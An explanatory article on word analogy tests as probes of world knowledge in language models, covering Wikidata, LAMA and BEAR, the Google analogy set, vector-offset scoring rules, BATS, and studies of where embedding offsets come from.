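# Word analogy benchmarks as a test of world knowledge in language models

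## What a word analogy test asks and what Wikidata records

A word analogy is a statement of the form "a is to b as c is to d", such as "Paris is to France as Rome is to Italy". In a word analogy test, a person or program has to supply the missing last term. In a variant, all four terms are given and the task is to judge whether the analogy holds. Since 2013, researchers have used such items to find out what computer models of language learn from text. Many of the items depend on facts about the world, like capitals, languages or birthplaces, so anyone with a large database of facts can produce them in bulk. Wikidata, the free database that runs alongside Wikipedia, is one such source. It is unclear whether a high score on these items shows that a model knows the facts, because solving an analogy usually requires more than knowing a fact, and sometimes requires less.

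### Three steps to an answer

Solving the item "Paris is to France as Rome is to ?" in the intended way takes three steps. The solver has to infer how the first two terms are related, here that Paris is the capital of France. It then has to apply that relation to the third term, which turns the item into the ordinary question "Which country is Rome the capital of?" Finally, it has to know that Rome is the capital of Italy.

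Cognitive scientists divide the task in a similar way. *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (Petersen, Stevenson and van der Plas, 2025) reviews their literature, which treats "mapping", seeing that Rome plays the same part as Paris, as the core of any analogy. "Retrieval", searching memory for something that fits, is a separate process. A solver who must produce the fourth term has to retrieve it, while one who picks from a list does not, but must still tell the right option from the others.

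A wrong answer can come from any of the three steps. Suppose a solver completes "France is to Paris as Australia is to ?" with "Sydney". The solver may believe that Sydney is the capital, or may know that the capital is Canberra but have taken the relation to be "largest city", which also fits Paris. A solver who has both the relation and the fact right could still answer "Paris" by applying the relation to the wrong country. Each of these counts as one error, so the score alone does not distinguish them.

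Right answers are ambiguous too, because a solver can reach them by a shortcut, a method that doesn't use the relation in the first pair. Given "Paris is to France as Rome is to ...", a solver could ignore the first pair and still guess "Italy", since no other country is so closely associated with Rome. Items about grammar have the opposite gap, since they require the relation in the first pair but no knowledge of the world. Petersen and colleagues give the example of "try" and "trying" followed by the made-up verb "zoop". The answer is plainly "zooping", whether or not "zoop" means anything.

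People also generally find "near" analogies, whose two pairs come from the same domain, easier than "far" ones such as planet : sun :: electron : nucleus. An analogy between two capitals and their countries is very near. Most items from a factual database will also be near, so their difficulty should come mainly from having to know the facts.

### How Wikidata stores a fact

Wikidata went online in October 2012. *Wikidata* (Vrandečić and Krötzsch, 2014) describes the problem that led to the project. Wikipedia's data was spread across 30 million articles in 287 languages, programs could hardly extract it, and articles gave different figures for the population of Rome. Wikidata keeps such data in one place, in a form that programs can read, and anyone may edit it. By October 2026 it held more than 123 million entities. *Knowledge Graphs*, a university lecture (Krötzsch, 2025), reports more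 than 1.6 billion statements in Wikidata as of November 2024.

Wikidata has a page, called an item (not to be confused with a test item), for each person, city, idea or other thing it covers. Every item has an identifier that starts with Q. Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web, is Q80. Relations also have pages, called properties, with identifiers that start with P. For example, "capital" is P36 and its inverse, "capital of", is P1376. A basic statement uses a property to link a subject to a value, as in (Paris, capital of, France). A fact in this form is called a triple. The value may be another item, a number, a date or a position on the map. The properties useful for word analogies are mostly those that link one item to another, because the fourth term has to be a word or a name.

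Wikidata's identifiers do not depend on any language. Readers see a label, a short description and a list of aliases, which editors can enter in several hundred languages. A label can change while the identifier stays the same, and two items can share a label. This arrangement is convenient for test builders because the same triple yields "Rome" and "Italy" in English and "Roma" and "Italia" in Italian, and the aliases show which other spellings or names should count as correct.

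Wikidata sorts items into kinds with two properties. "Instance of" (P31) links an individual to a class, and "subclass of" (P279) links a class to a wider one. For example, natural science is a subclass of science. Wikidata's page *subclass of (P279)* defines the property to mean that all instances of the narrower class are also instances of the wider one, and warns against confusing it with "instance of". The convention for choosing a class might surprise an outsider. In the tutorial *Instances and Classes*, the film director George Lucas is an instance of "human", the most general class that fits, and his directing is recorded under a different property, "occupation" (P106). Anyone who wants a list of film directors, or wrong options of the same type as the right one, has to know where the editors put the information.

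A bare triple often omits important context. One source gives Rome's population as 2,651,040, but that figure is an estimate for 2010. Wikidata records the year and the method as qualifiers, which are further property-value pairs attached to the statement. Similarly, the statement that Berners-Lee's employer is CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, has the qualifier "end time: 1994". Editors can also add references and rank a statement as preferred, normal or deprecated, because Wikidata is designed to hold conflicting claims where its sources disagree.

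Much of this is lost when someone builds a test from Wikidata. Krötzsch explains that Wikidata's export format links a subject directly to a value only for the top-ranked statements about each subject and property. The qualifiers are stored on a separate node. A test builder who collects only the direct links gets clean triples, but a job that ended in 1994 can then look current unless another statement outranks it.

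### From triples to test items

Two Wikidata triples with the same property can be turned into an analogy item. For example, (Paris, capital of, France) and (Rome, capital of, Italy) become "Paris is to France as Rome is to Italy" when the property is dropped. This assumes that the property stands for the same relation in both triples, but Ilievski, Pujara and Shenoy found in *Does Wikidata Support Analogical Reasoning?* (2022) that it does not always do so.

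The number of items grows much faster than the number of facts, because each item combines two pairs. Any of the n pairs can come first and any of the other n − 1 can come second, which makes n(n − 1) items. Order matters because swapping the pairs in "Paris is to France as Rome is to ?" changes the answer from Italy to France. Fifty capitals and their countries give 50 × 49 = 2,450 items.

Those 2,450 items make a result look more precise than it is, because they contain only 50 facts. Each country is the answer to 49 items, so a model that doesn't know one capital can miss all 49, or 2% of the test. A model can also get a full score by linking each capital to its country by association alone, without using the first pair in any item.

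### Three kinds of model

The oldest models covered here are static embeddings, such as word2vec, GloVe and fastText. They give each word one fixed vector, a long list of numbers, learned from which words appear near each other in text, so words that occur in similar surroundings get similar vectors. "Paris" has the same vector whether the sentence is about the city in France or the one in Texas. A static embedding cannot take a question as input, so researchers test it with arithmetic, using the difference between two words' vectors (the vector offset) to represent their relation.

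Masked language models learn to predict hidden words in a sentence from the words on both sides. The best known is BERT, which Google researchers introduced in 2018. In these models, the representation of "Paris" depends on the sentence around it.

Other models, often called causal language models, predict the next word from the words before it. They assign a probability to a whole text by multiplying the probabilities of its successive words:

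$$p(w_1, \dots, w_N) = \prod_{t=1}^{N} p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

The GPT and Llama families work this way. In practice, both kinds of model process tokens, which may be words or pieces of words, and this has caused a lot of trouble for people testing factual knowledge.

### Fill-in-the-blank probes

The obvious way to get a fact from a language model is to have it complete a sentence. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) introduced the first widely used test of this kind, LAMA ("language model analysis"). Its largest part covered 41 relations from Wikidata, with at most 1,000 facts each. For each relation, the researchers wrote a template by hand, such as "[S] was born in [O]", then filled in the subject and left the object blank. They defined a model as knowing a fact if it could fill the blank. Each model ranked about 21,000 candidate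 words, and its score was precision at 1 (P@1), the share of blanks for which the correct word came first.

On the Wikidata part, the larger version of BERT reached a P@1 of 32.3% and the smaller version 31.1%. No other language model in the study scored above 18.3%. But a rule that always gives the most common answer for each relation would have scored 22.0%. On one-to-one relations such as "capital of", that rule scores under 2%, while the larger BERT scored 74.5%. So BERT did best on capitals, which are also the facts that analogy tests use most.

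LAMA's answers had to be single tokens, which ruled out many names, and some of its relations were lopsided. Wiland, Ploner and Akbik (2024) point out that "Antarctica" was the right answer to 72% of the questions about continents. Their test, *BEAR*, also drawn from Wikidata, has 7,731 items across 60 relations, with a balanced set of answers for each relation. It replaces the blank with one complete sentence per option, such as "The capital of Uganda is Kampala" or "The capital of Uganda is Thimphu", and counts the sentence to which the model gives the highest probability as its answer. For a causal model, a sentence's score is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. For a masked model, the test hides each token in turn and adds up the log-probabilities, with a correction for words of several tokens. The same test therefore works for both kinds of model and allows names of any length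 as answers.

Scores on BEAR ranged from 11.4% to 66.9%, with the highest from a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters; random choice gives 4.7%. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik, 2026) ran BEAR on newer models such as Qwen3.5 and Gemma 3 to see whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy, and found most of the models overconfident. *Toward a Gricean Retreat* (2026) uses eight relations from LAMA's data, chosen so that each question has only one right answer.

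### The case for leaving the relation unnamed

*Probing Relational Knowledge in Language Models via Word Analogies* (Rezaee and Camacho-Collados, 2022) gives a reason to use an analogy instead of asking for the capital of France directly. The prompt "The capital of France is" contains the word "capital", which often appears with "France" and "Paris" in the text that models learn from. A model might produce "Paris" from this association alone, without grasping what a capital is. An analogy item removes that cue because it shows the relation through an example, such as Rome and Italy, and never names it.

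Petroni and colleagues had already cautioned that BERT might owe its results to subjects and objects that occur together in its training text. There is also evidence that a prompt's wording matters a good deal, at least for older models. *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* (2019) introduced a version of LAMA that puts a wrong word and a question mark before each sentence (such as "Talk?" before a sentence about birds) to test whether the word would affect the answer. Wiland and colleagues reworded the relation instead. When they replaced "The capital of ..." with a sentence about where a country "has its governmental seat", the accuracy of the smaller BERT model fell by roughly 80%. Far too few countries seat their government outside the capital to explain this drop, and the Llama 2 models showed no drop. This comparison fits Rezaee and Camacho-Collados's suspicion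 for BERT and weakens it for later models, though it covers only one relation and two wordings.

The relation word is only one of the cues. Petroni and colleagues found that BERT did better on facts whose subject and object had similar word vectors, a cue that comes from the two names. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) tested a small model trained first on English and then on Persian, comparing each fact with four wrong options. The model did much better when they drew those options at random from the other answers to the same relation than when they picked options close to the truth. A Persian-sounding name is often enough to pick out an Iranian city as somebody's birthplace when the other options are random, but not when they are also Iranian cities.

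An analogy item doesn't remove this second cue. In "Paris is to France as Rome is to ?", "Rome" still comes right before the gap and suggests "Italy", whether or not the word "capital" appears. Failures on analogies are also harder to interpret. When a model cannot complete "Rome is the capital of ...", either it lacks the fact or the wording kept it from producing the answer. When it fails on the analogy, another possibility is that it has the fact but inferred the wrong relation from Paris and France.

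## The Google analogy test set and scoring by vector offset

The Google analogy test set is the best-known collection of word analogy items. Mikolov and colleagues (2013) wrote it for *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* to compare ways of learning static embeddings, including the two methods that became word2vec. It has 19,544 items on 14 relations. Nine relations, with 10,675 items, concern the forms of words, such as singular and plural. The other five, which Mikolov and colleagues call semantic, have 8,869 items.

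Almost all of the semantic items depend on facts about the world. *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies* (Linzen, 2016) lists 5,030 items on capitals and their countries, 2,467 on American cities and their states, and 866 on countries and their currencies. Only the remaining 506, on male and female words such as "brother" and "sister", need no such facts. Capitals alone make up 57% of the semantic items, so a model's semantic score depends mostly on how well it does on capitals.

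Mikolov and colleagues listed the pairs for each relation by hand and then combined two pairs to make each item. From 68 large American cities and their states, for example, they could have made 68 × 67 = 4,556 items, and they drew about half that number at random. They used only single words, which excluded New York.

In the capital items, the solver is given a capital and must name its country, as in "Athens is to Greece as Oslo is to ?". The solver has to know which country Oslo is in, but not that Oslo is the capital. If Bergen replaced Oslo, the best answer would still be Norway.

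### How the vector offset picks an answer

For "a is to b as c is to ?", Mikolov and colleagues add the vector offset b − a to the vector of c, which should lead to a point near d. The answer is the word x whose vector has the highest cosine with that point:

$$\hat{d} = \arg\max_{x \notin \{a,b,c\}} \cos(x,\; b - a + c), \qquad \cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The condition under "arg max" excludes the three question words from the possible answers. An item is correct only if the top-ranked word is exactly the listed one, so a synonym counts as an error.

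When trained on the same text, word2vec's skip-gram model got 55% of the semantic items right, and an older recurrent network got 9%. A larger skip-gram model trained on six billion words reached 66%.

A toy example with three numbers per word shows how the rule works. Let France be (1, 0, 0), Paris (0.9, 0, 0.3), Italy (0, 1, 0) and Rome (0, 0.7, 0.7). For "France is to Paris as Italy is to ?", the target is

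$$(0.9, 0, 0.3) - (1, 0, 0) + (0, 1, 0) = (-0.1,\; 1,\; 0.3)$$

The vector Paris − France + Italy has a cosine of 0.95 with Italy and 0.88 with Rome, so Rome is chosen only because the rule excludes Italy. Rome is also the nearest word to Italy itself, with a cosine of 0.71, compared with 0 for both France and Paris. A solver that ignored the first pair and picked Italy's nearest neighbour would therefore also answer Rome.

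A real vocabulary has hundreds of thousands of candidates, and some of them lie closer to the target than the right answer does. If the toy vocabulary also had Milan at (0, 0.8, 0.6), Milan's cosine with the target would be 0.93, and the method would return Milan instead of Rome.

Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Linguistic Regularities in Sparse and Explicit Word Representations*, found real errors of this kind and explained them. They showed that when all vectors have length 1, the rule is equivalent to choosing the word that maximises

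$$\cos(x, c) - \cos(x, a) + \cos(x, b)$$

The rule favors a word that is similar to b and c but unlike a, and one large similarity can outweigh the rest. For "London is to England as Baghdad is to ?", one set of vectors gave Mosul, another Iraqi city. Mosul's cosine with Baghdad was 0.755, while Iraq's was 0.631. Iraq, being a country, was slightly more similar to England (0.153 against 0.130), but this was far too little to make up the difference.

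Levy and Goldberg proposed multiplying the similarities instead of adding them:

$$\hat{d} = \arg\max_{x \notin \{a,b,c\}} \frac{\cos(x, c)\,\cos(x, b)}{\cos(x, a) + \varepsilon}$$

Here ε is 0.001 and prevents division by zero. Multiplication gives more weight to differences between small numbers, and with this formula Iraq scores 0.736 and Mosul 0.691. Iraq scores higher only because this example uses the raw cosines. Cosines between word2vec vectors can be negative, so for these vectors Levy and Goldberg first rescale each cosine to lie between 0 and 1. With rescaled cosines, Mosul would still score higher, by 0.87 to 0.83. Over the whole Google set, the multiplicative rule raised the accuracy of their word2vec vectors from 62.7% to 66.7%.

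Accuracy varied widely among the relations in that average. With the multiplicative rule, the same vectors scored 91% on the capitals of well-known countries, 57% on cities and states, and 15% on currencies. Many of the wrong answers were repeated. "Fresno", a city, was the wrong answer given for 82 of the city-to-state items, all of which ask for a state.

Levy and Goldberg also tried a rule that depends only on the relation. It picks the word whose offset from c is most nearly parallel to the offset between a and b, however far away the word is. Accuracy on the Google set fell to 14.5%, so most of the additive rule's success must depend on how close the candidates are to the words in the question.

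### When the question's own words can win

When Linzen let the additive rule return any word, including the input words, it returned c ("Italy" in the toy example) in 93% of cases and b in another 5%.

Two later studies measured the effect on the Google set's scores. *The word analogy testing caveat* (Schluter, 2018) used GloVe vectors, and *Fair is Better than Sensational* (Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot, 2019) used word2vec vectors trained on Google News. The first three rows below show Schluter's results, and the last two show those of Nissim and colleagues.

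| Vectors | Rule | Question words barred | Question words allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, 50 numbers per word | additive | 46.2% | 30.4% |
| GloVe, 100 numbers per word | additive | 63.2% | 33.5% |
| GloVe, 300 numbers per word | additive | 71.9% | 19.4% |
| word2vec | additive | 74% | 21% |
| word2vec | multiplicative | 75% | 47% |

The 300-dimensional GloVe vectors score highest under the usual rule, which excludes the question words as answers, and lowest without that exclusion, so the choice of rule can reverse a comparison between models. Schluter and Linzen both found that the question word returned in place of the right answer without the exclusion is nearly always c, while Nissim and colleagues report that it is more often b.

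Linzen points out that a person who understands the task would also rule out the question's words as answers, so excluding them isn't cheating in itself. But success under this rule doesn't show that "capital of" corresponds to a consistent direction in the vector space, which many people had concluded from the high scores.

The rule against returning an input word also makes some factual items impossible to answer. Nissim and colleagues note that Singapore has the same name as its capital, and that in relations like country to language, the correct answer can be the second word of the analogy. In "Bolivia is to Spanish as Peru is to ?", for instance, the rule excludes "Spanish". The same problem arises whenever two subjects share an object, and Wikidata has many such cases, such as the countries that use the euro. A test builder has to remove these items or change the rule.

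### How much the first pair contributes

To see how much the first pair helps, Linzen tested baselines that omit parts of the question. One ignores a and b and returns the nearest neighbour of c. Another ignores only a and returns the word closest to b + c. He applied the baselines to three sets of word2vec vectors, which differed in how many words on either side counted as a word's context during training.

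With a five-word context, the full rule scored 60% on the Google set, the baseline that omits *a* scored 31%, and the nearest neighbour of *c* scored 24%. With a two-word context, the scores were 53%, 12% and 11%. The two-word vectors scored lower on the full rule but beat the baselines by more, so they gave better evidence that the first pair had helped. On plurals, the nearest-neighbour baseline reached 70% with the five-word vectors. Even subtracting the offset instead of adding it, which moves away from the supposed answer, got 45% of the plurals right.

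Linzen then reversed the items, so that "Athens is to Greece as Oslo is to ?" became "Greece is to Athens as Norway is to ?". If the relation were a consistent offset, the direction should not matter. But accuracy fell by 11 points on average, with larger falls for well-known capitals (from 90% to 53%) and for American cities and states (from 69% to 17%). Accuracy fell for cities because a state has many cities, so a reversed item about California has several true answers but accepts only one. This doesn't apply to capitals, but a reversed capital item does require the solver to pick the capital from among a country's cities, which the original direction does not. That may explain some of the fall, though a change in which words happen to be neighbours also matters. Across the relations, changes in the full rule's accuracy had a correlation of 0.72 with changes in the nearest-neighbour baseline.

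Another way to measure the contribution of the first pair is in bits, where each bit halves the number of candidates. *On the Information Content of Predictions in Word Analogy Tests* (2022) does this for GloVe vectors with a vocabulary of 400,000 words. On the Google set, the third word supplied about 15.3 bits on average, and the first pair added about 1.8. This means the third word narrows the vocabulary to about ten words, and the first pair narrows those to about three. The first pair therefore contributes some information, but much less than an accuracy of 70% or 80% would suggest.

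### Why closeness matters

Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017), in *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, sorted 98,000 items by the similarity between the words in them. Accuracy under the additive rule generally fell as the words became less similar. This pattern held for both GloVe and word2vec, even when they accepted the correct answer anywhere in the top three or five results. The multiplicative rule had the same weakness.

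Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, explain the pattern with some algebra. Apart from a scaling factor, the score of the correct answer d is the dot product of d with b − a + c, which splits into three terms:

$$(b - a + c)\cdot d \;=\; c \cdot d \;+\; (b-a)\cdot(d-c) \;+\; (b-a)\cdot c$$

The first term, c · d, measures how similar the third word is to the answer. The middle term measures whether the two offsets agree, which is what the test is meant to detect. The last term does not depend on d. In the toy example, the three terms are 0.70, 0.21 and 0, so most of Rome's score comes from its similarity to Italy. Fournier and colleagues computed the same terms for real word2vec vectors, and the similarity term was usually much larger than the others.

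Researchers disagree somewhat about the reason. Rogers and colleagues suspected that offsets are typically too small to move the target away from c, as in the toy example. But Fournier and colleagues found that real offsets are about as long as the word vectors themselves. They attributed the problem to offsets for the same relation pointing in rather different directions.

Rogers and colleagues asked for the word that relates to "marry" as "reacquire" relates to "acquire", then repeated the question with nine other pairs that add "re-". Only "apply" and "reapply" led to "remarry". The other answers included "fiancée", "eloped" and "marrying". Only the example pair changed, so it alone determined whether the answer was correct. A single wrong answer is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the fact being tested.

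### BATS, a wider set of relations

With so many items on capitals, the Google set left open how well the method works on other facts. Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka (2016), in *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings*, built the Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS) to find out. It has 40 relations with 50 pairs each, and so 2,450 items per relation. The relations fall into four groups of ten:

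- inflection, such as "follow" and "follows";
- derivation, such as "create" and "recreate";
- lexicographic relations between word meanings, such as "sofa" and "couch";
- encyclopedic relations, such as Peru and Spanish.

The encyclopedic group comes closest to a test of world knowledge. It covers capitals, languages, British cities and their counties, the nationalities and occupations of famous people, and the colours of things. Several of its other relations, such as the names of young animals, are closer to vocabulary. When an item has several acceptable answers, BATS accepts any of those listed. This partly addresses the objection that scoring on the Google set assumes a single correct answer.

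Gladkova and colleagues trained GloVe vectors that scored 80.4% on the Google set, better than the published GloVe result at the time, but only 28.5% on BATS. The fall affected factual relations as well as grammar and synonyms. In the researchers' scores for each relation, a model built from word counts got 77% of the items on capitals right, but only 28% on languages, 18% on British counties, 15% on occupations and 10% on nationalities. Capitals are by far the easiest encyclopedic relation in BATS, and they dominate the Google set, so a high semantic score on the Google set is a poor guide to how a model will do on other kinds of facts.

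Excluding the question's own words from the possible answers probably lowers some of these scores, because many countries share a language and many things share a colour, so a question word can be the right answer. When Fournier and colleagues allowed these words, word2vec's accuracy on inflection fell from 68.6% to 9.9%, but its accuracy on encyclopedic questions barely changed (19.8% with the exclusion, 20.3% without). On the encyclopedic questions, the items word2vec lost by wrongly returning a question word were probably offset by items where a question word was the right answer.

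### Learning a relation from many pairs

A low score on BATS could mean that the vectors lack the information or that the offset fails to extract it. In *Word Embeddings, Analogies, and Machine Learning*, Drozd, Gladkova and Matsuoka (2016) argued for the second explanation. They noted that the words in any single pair also differ in ways unrelated to the relation being tested. For example, "queen" is also the name of a band, so its vector differs from that of "king" in more than gender.

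One remedy is to average the offsets of many pairs. Mikolov and colleagues had already found that averaging ten pairs raised the accuracy of their best models by about 10 points. Drozd and colleagues also proposed a different method, LRCos. To find the capital of France, LRCos first trains a logistic regression classifier, a simple statistical model, to recognise capitals, using known capitals as positive examples and countries and random words as negative ones. It then scores every word in the vocabulary by multiplying the classifier's probability that the word is a capital by the word's cosine with France. The highest-scoring word is the answer. The BATS experiments used 48 pairs of a relation to train each method and the remaining two to test it.

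The table gives the results on BATS for word2vec's skip-gram vectors.

| Group | Offset of one pair | Average offset | LRCos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | 61.0% | 69.8% | 87.2% |
| Derivation | 11.2% | 15.2% | 45.6% |
| Lexicographic | 9.1% | 9.6% | 15.4% |
| Encyclopedic | 26.5% | 34.6% | 43.6% |

LRCos was not always the best method, since GloVe vectors scored higher on the encyclopedic relations with the average offset (44.8%) than with LRCos (40.6%). Both methods still beat the single offset by a wide margin on these relations, so the vectors hold information that the usual scoring misses. Rogers and colleagues found that LRCos does just as well when the question's own words can be answers.

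However, the LRCos classifier learns only which words are capitals, not which capital goes with which country, so LRCos doesn't quite recover the relation. Shuffling the training pairs so that France went with Beijing and China with Ottawa would not change its answers. LRCos finds the capital closest to France, which is a good way to find Paris, but it does so by combining word type with word similarity, two of the simpler things that an analogy score might reflect. As Rogers and colleagues point out, it also gets less accurate with distance and only suits relations whose answers form a clear class.

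### Comparing true pairs with shuffled pairs

Shuffling the pairs is a useful test. Schluter had argued that nothing in the training of static embeddings requires matched pairs to have similar offsets. Training puts words with similar contexts near each other, so nationalities form one cluster and languages another. Swapping the vectors of "Dane" and "Frenchman" would not change the average similarity among the nationalities, but the offset from "Dane" to "Danish" would no longer resemble the offset from "Spaniard" to "Spanish".

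Fournier and colleagues turned this idea into a measurement. If countries lie in one region of the space and capitals in another, every offset from a country to a capital will point in roughly the same direction, even if the capital belongs to a different country. To separate this effect from the relation itself, they compute the cosine between every two offsets for a relation, then shuffle the second words so that every pair is wrong and compute the cosines again. Their pairing consistency score is the chance that a cosine drawn from the true pairs is higher than one drawn from the shuffled pairs, averaged over 50 shuffles. A score of 0.5 means the true pairs are no more parallel than the shuffled ones, and a score of 1 means every cosine from the true pairs is higher than every cosine from the shuffled pairs.

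For word2vec vectors on BATS, the score was 0.851 for inflection and 0.679 for derivation, but only 0.559 for the encyclopedic relations and 0.539 for the lexicographic ones. Among the encyclopedic relations, the average cosine between offsets was also only slightly higher for the true pairs (0.198) than for shuffled ones (0.170). Most of the agreement between offsets therefore remains when every country is paired with the wrong capital and every animal with the wrong young. These figures are averages over ten relations, so capitals may do better than the rest.

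The new measure also changes the ranking of embeddings. Numberbatch, which draws on the ConceptNet database of general knowledge, scored only 5.6% on the encyclopedic items by the usual rule, compared with 19.8% for word2vec. But its pairing consistency, 0.674, was the highest of the six embeddings tested. Fournier and colleagues conclude that vectors encode some relations as directions, and that researchers should drop the standard arithmetic test. Vectors with a low pairing score may still contain the facts, because they could encode the link between a country and its capital in some form other than a shared direction.

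*Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy* (2026) defends the arithmetic. Liu, Marjieh and colleagues gave six language models 846 analogy items that people had completed in an earlier study. The parallelogram is the shape that a, b, c and d form if the two offsets are equal. The models' answers fitted it better than the human answers did, as measured with GloVe vectors. Human raters also preferred the answers of five of the six models to the human answers, by at most 0.18 points on a seven-point scale, and answers that fitted the parallelogram better tended to get higher ratings. This suggests that b − a + c captures something about what makes an analogy good. But most of the items involved relations with many acceptable answers, such as part and whole or cause and effect, so the result has little bearing on whether the rule can test knowledge of facts.

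## Where vector offsets come from

If word2vec completes "Paris is to France as Madrid is to ?" with "Spain", the obvious explanation is that its training text contained sentences such as "Madrid is the capital of Spain". Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos (2020) tested this explanation in *Understanding the Source of Semantic Regularities in Word Embeddings* by deleting such sentences and retraining the vectors.

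### Training without the pairs

Chiang and colleagues started with about 106 million sentences from web pages. For each relation in the Google set or BATS, they deleted every sentence that contained both words of any of the relation's pairs. For capitals, this removed every sentence with both "Lisbon" and "Portugal". They then trained new word2vec vectors on the remaining text and tested them on that relation with the usual offset rule.

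Deleting sentences also makes the words in them rarer, and rare words tend to get worse vectors. To separate this effect from the loss of the pairs, the researchers repeated the experiment, this time replacing each sentence that had "Lisbon" and "Portugal" with one new sentence with "Lisbon" and another with "Portugal". A stricter version replaced every sentence containing any two words from the relation's list, such as "Lisbon" and "Madrid". On the Google set's longer list of capitals, this affected 452,915 sentences instead of 79,060.

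The table shows accuracy for some of the relations before and after the replacements.

| Relation | Full text | Sentences with a pair replaced | Sentences with any two listed words replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google: capitals of well-known countries | 61.7% | 52.4% | 51.6% |
| Google: capitals of the world | 49.4% | 32.7% | 33.6% |
| Google: American cities and states | 14.1% | 7.7% | 9.1% |
| Google: currencies | 8.7% | 6.9% | 6.2% |
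| Google: male and female words | 91.1% | 82.0% | 72.9% |
| BATS: capitals | 71.6% | 55.8% | 59.6% |
| BATS: languages | 26.7% | 24.9% | 19.6% |
| BATS: nationalities of famous people | 20.6% | 18.1% | 16.1% |
| BATS: occupations of famous people | 45.1% | 42.1% | 34.9% |

When the researchers replaced only the sentences that contained both words of a pair, average accuracy fell from 51.9% to 43.9% on the six Google relations they used, and from 18.3% to 16.4% on 20 BATS relations. They call the loss marginal, which seems fair for most of BATS, but accuracy fell by a third on capitals of the world and by nearly half on cities and states. The pattern was similar when they trained on Wikipedia, where deleting the sentences cut accuracy on world capitals from 66.8% to 48.1%. Sentences that name both the capital and the country therefore help, but most of the accuracy on capitals remained without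 them.

The results for famous people's occupations show why the replacements matter. When the researchers deleted every sentence containing any two names or occupations from the list, without replacing them, accuracy fell from 45.1% to 12.0%. With replacement sentences, it was 34.9%. Most of the drop therefore came from the words becoming rare, and the rest from the loss of sentences that linked them.

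After the deletions, many correct answers still ranked near the top of the candidate list. For "Australia is to Canberra as Spain is to ?", Madrid ranked fifth, and the top two answers were Barcelona and Valencia. The vectors still grouped Madrid with other large Spanish cities but no longer distinguished it as the capital. Across the world capitals, the correct answer was among the top 50 candidates for 80.5% of items after the replacements, compared with 91.2% before.

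However, the researchers matched exact words, so a sentence about "the Spanish capital, Madrid" stayed in the training text unless it also contained "Spain". Even the stricter version left such sentences in. The results show that the vectors can capture a relation without sentences that name both members of a pair, but not that they can do so without any text that states the fact.

### Words as bundles of attributes

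Chiang and colleagues suggest that the vector for "Madrid" still reflects a busy European city with government buildings, because it gets those features from other sentences. Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, worked out mathematically how features of this kind could produce offsets. In their model, a word is a list of attributes, each with the value +1 or −1, such as royal or not royal and female or male. Each attribute independently affects which words appear near each other:

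$$\frac{P(i,j)}{P(i)\,P(j)} = \prod_{k=1}^{d} P^{(k)}\!\left(\alpha_i^{(k)}, \alpha_j^{(k)}\right)$$

The left side is how often words i and j appear together, relative to chance. The right side has one factor for each of the d attributes, and α is a word's value on that attribute. In the simplest version, the factor is 1 + s when the two words agree on the attribute and 1 − s when they differ, where s is the attribute's strength, between 0 and 1.

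Suppose royalty has a strength of 0.5 and gender a strength of 0.2. "King" and "queen" agree on royalty and differ on gender, so they appear together 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2 times as often as chance would predict. "King" and "woman" differ on both, so they appear together only 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 times as often as chance would predict.

Now take any other word, such as "beard", and compare how likely it is to appear near "king" and near "queen". These two words differ only in gender, so every other factor cancels. The same happens with "man" and "woman", which gives

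$$\frac{P(\text{beard} \mid \text{king})}{P(\text{beard} \mid \text{queen})} = \frac{P(\text{beard} \mid \text{man})}{P(\text{beard} \mid \text{woman})}$$

If "beard" counts as male, both ratios are 1.2 / 0.8 = 1.5. In this model the equality follows from the attributes, whereas earlier theories of word analogies assumed that such ratios would be roughly equal.

Static embeddings compress statistics of this kind into short vectors, and in the model each attribute gets its own component. For a vocabulary of just four words, with strength s₁ for royalty and s₂ for gender, Korchinski and colleagues derive these vectors, apart from a common factor:

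| Word | Vector |
|---|---|
| man | (1, −√s₁, −√s₂) |
| woman | (1, −√s₁, +√s₂) |
| king | (1, +√s₁, −√s₂) |
| queen | (1, +√s₁, +√s₂) |

Subtracting "man" from "king" leaves (0, 2√s₁, 0), which has only a royalty component. Adding "woman" gives (1, √s₁, √s₂), the vector for "queen". With only two numbers per word, the gender component would be lost, and "king" and "queen" would have the same vector. With more attributes, the arithmetic still works exactly if the vectors come from the logarithm of the co-occurrence ratio, as in GloVe, because the logarithm turns the product over attributes into a sum.

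Capitals would work the same way. If "Paris" combines being French with being a capital city, and "Madrid" combines being Spanish with being a capital city, then the step from "Paris" to "France" matches the step from "Madrid" to "Spain", because both swap a capital for a country and keep the nationality the same.

### Why the offsets survive

This model also explains why an offset can persist without the sentences that Chiang and colleagues deleted. Eight attributes give 2⁸ = 256 possible words and a table of 65,536 co-occurrence figures. Each word has exactly one partner that differs from it only in gender, so deleting the co-occurrences of all these pairs changes 256 figures, or 0.4% of the table. The male component of the vector for "king" comes from how often the word appears with all the other words, and "queen" is only one of them.

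To make the argument precise, Korchinski and colleagues compare the strength of the patterns in the table that carry the attributes with the disturbance from wiping out the pairs. The strength (an eigenvalue) grows in proportion to the number of words, while the disturbance grows at most with the square root of that number. With 256 words, the disturbance is on the order of 16, compared with a strength on the order of 256. With a million words, it would be about 1,000, compared with a million. In the model, analogies also hold when most combinations of attributes have no word. With 12 attributes, they still worked well after the researchers removed 85% of the words at random and added noise.

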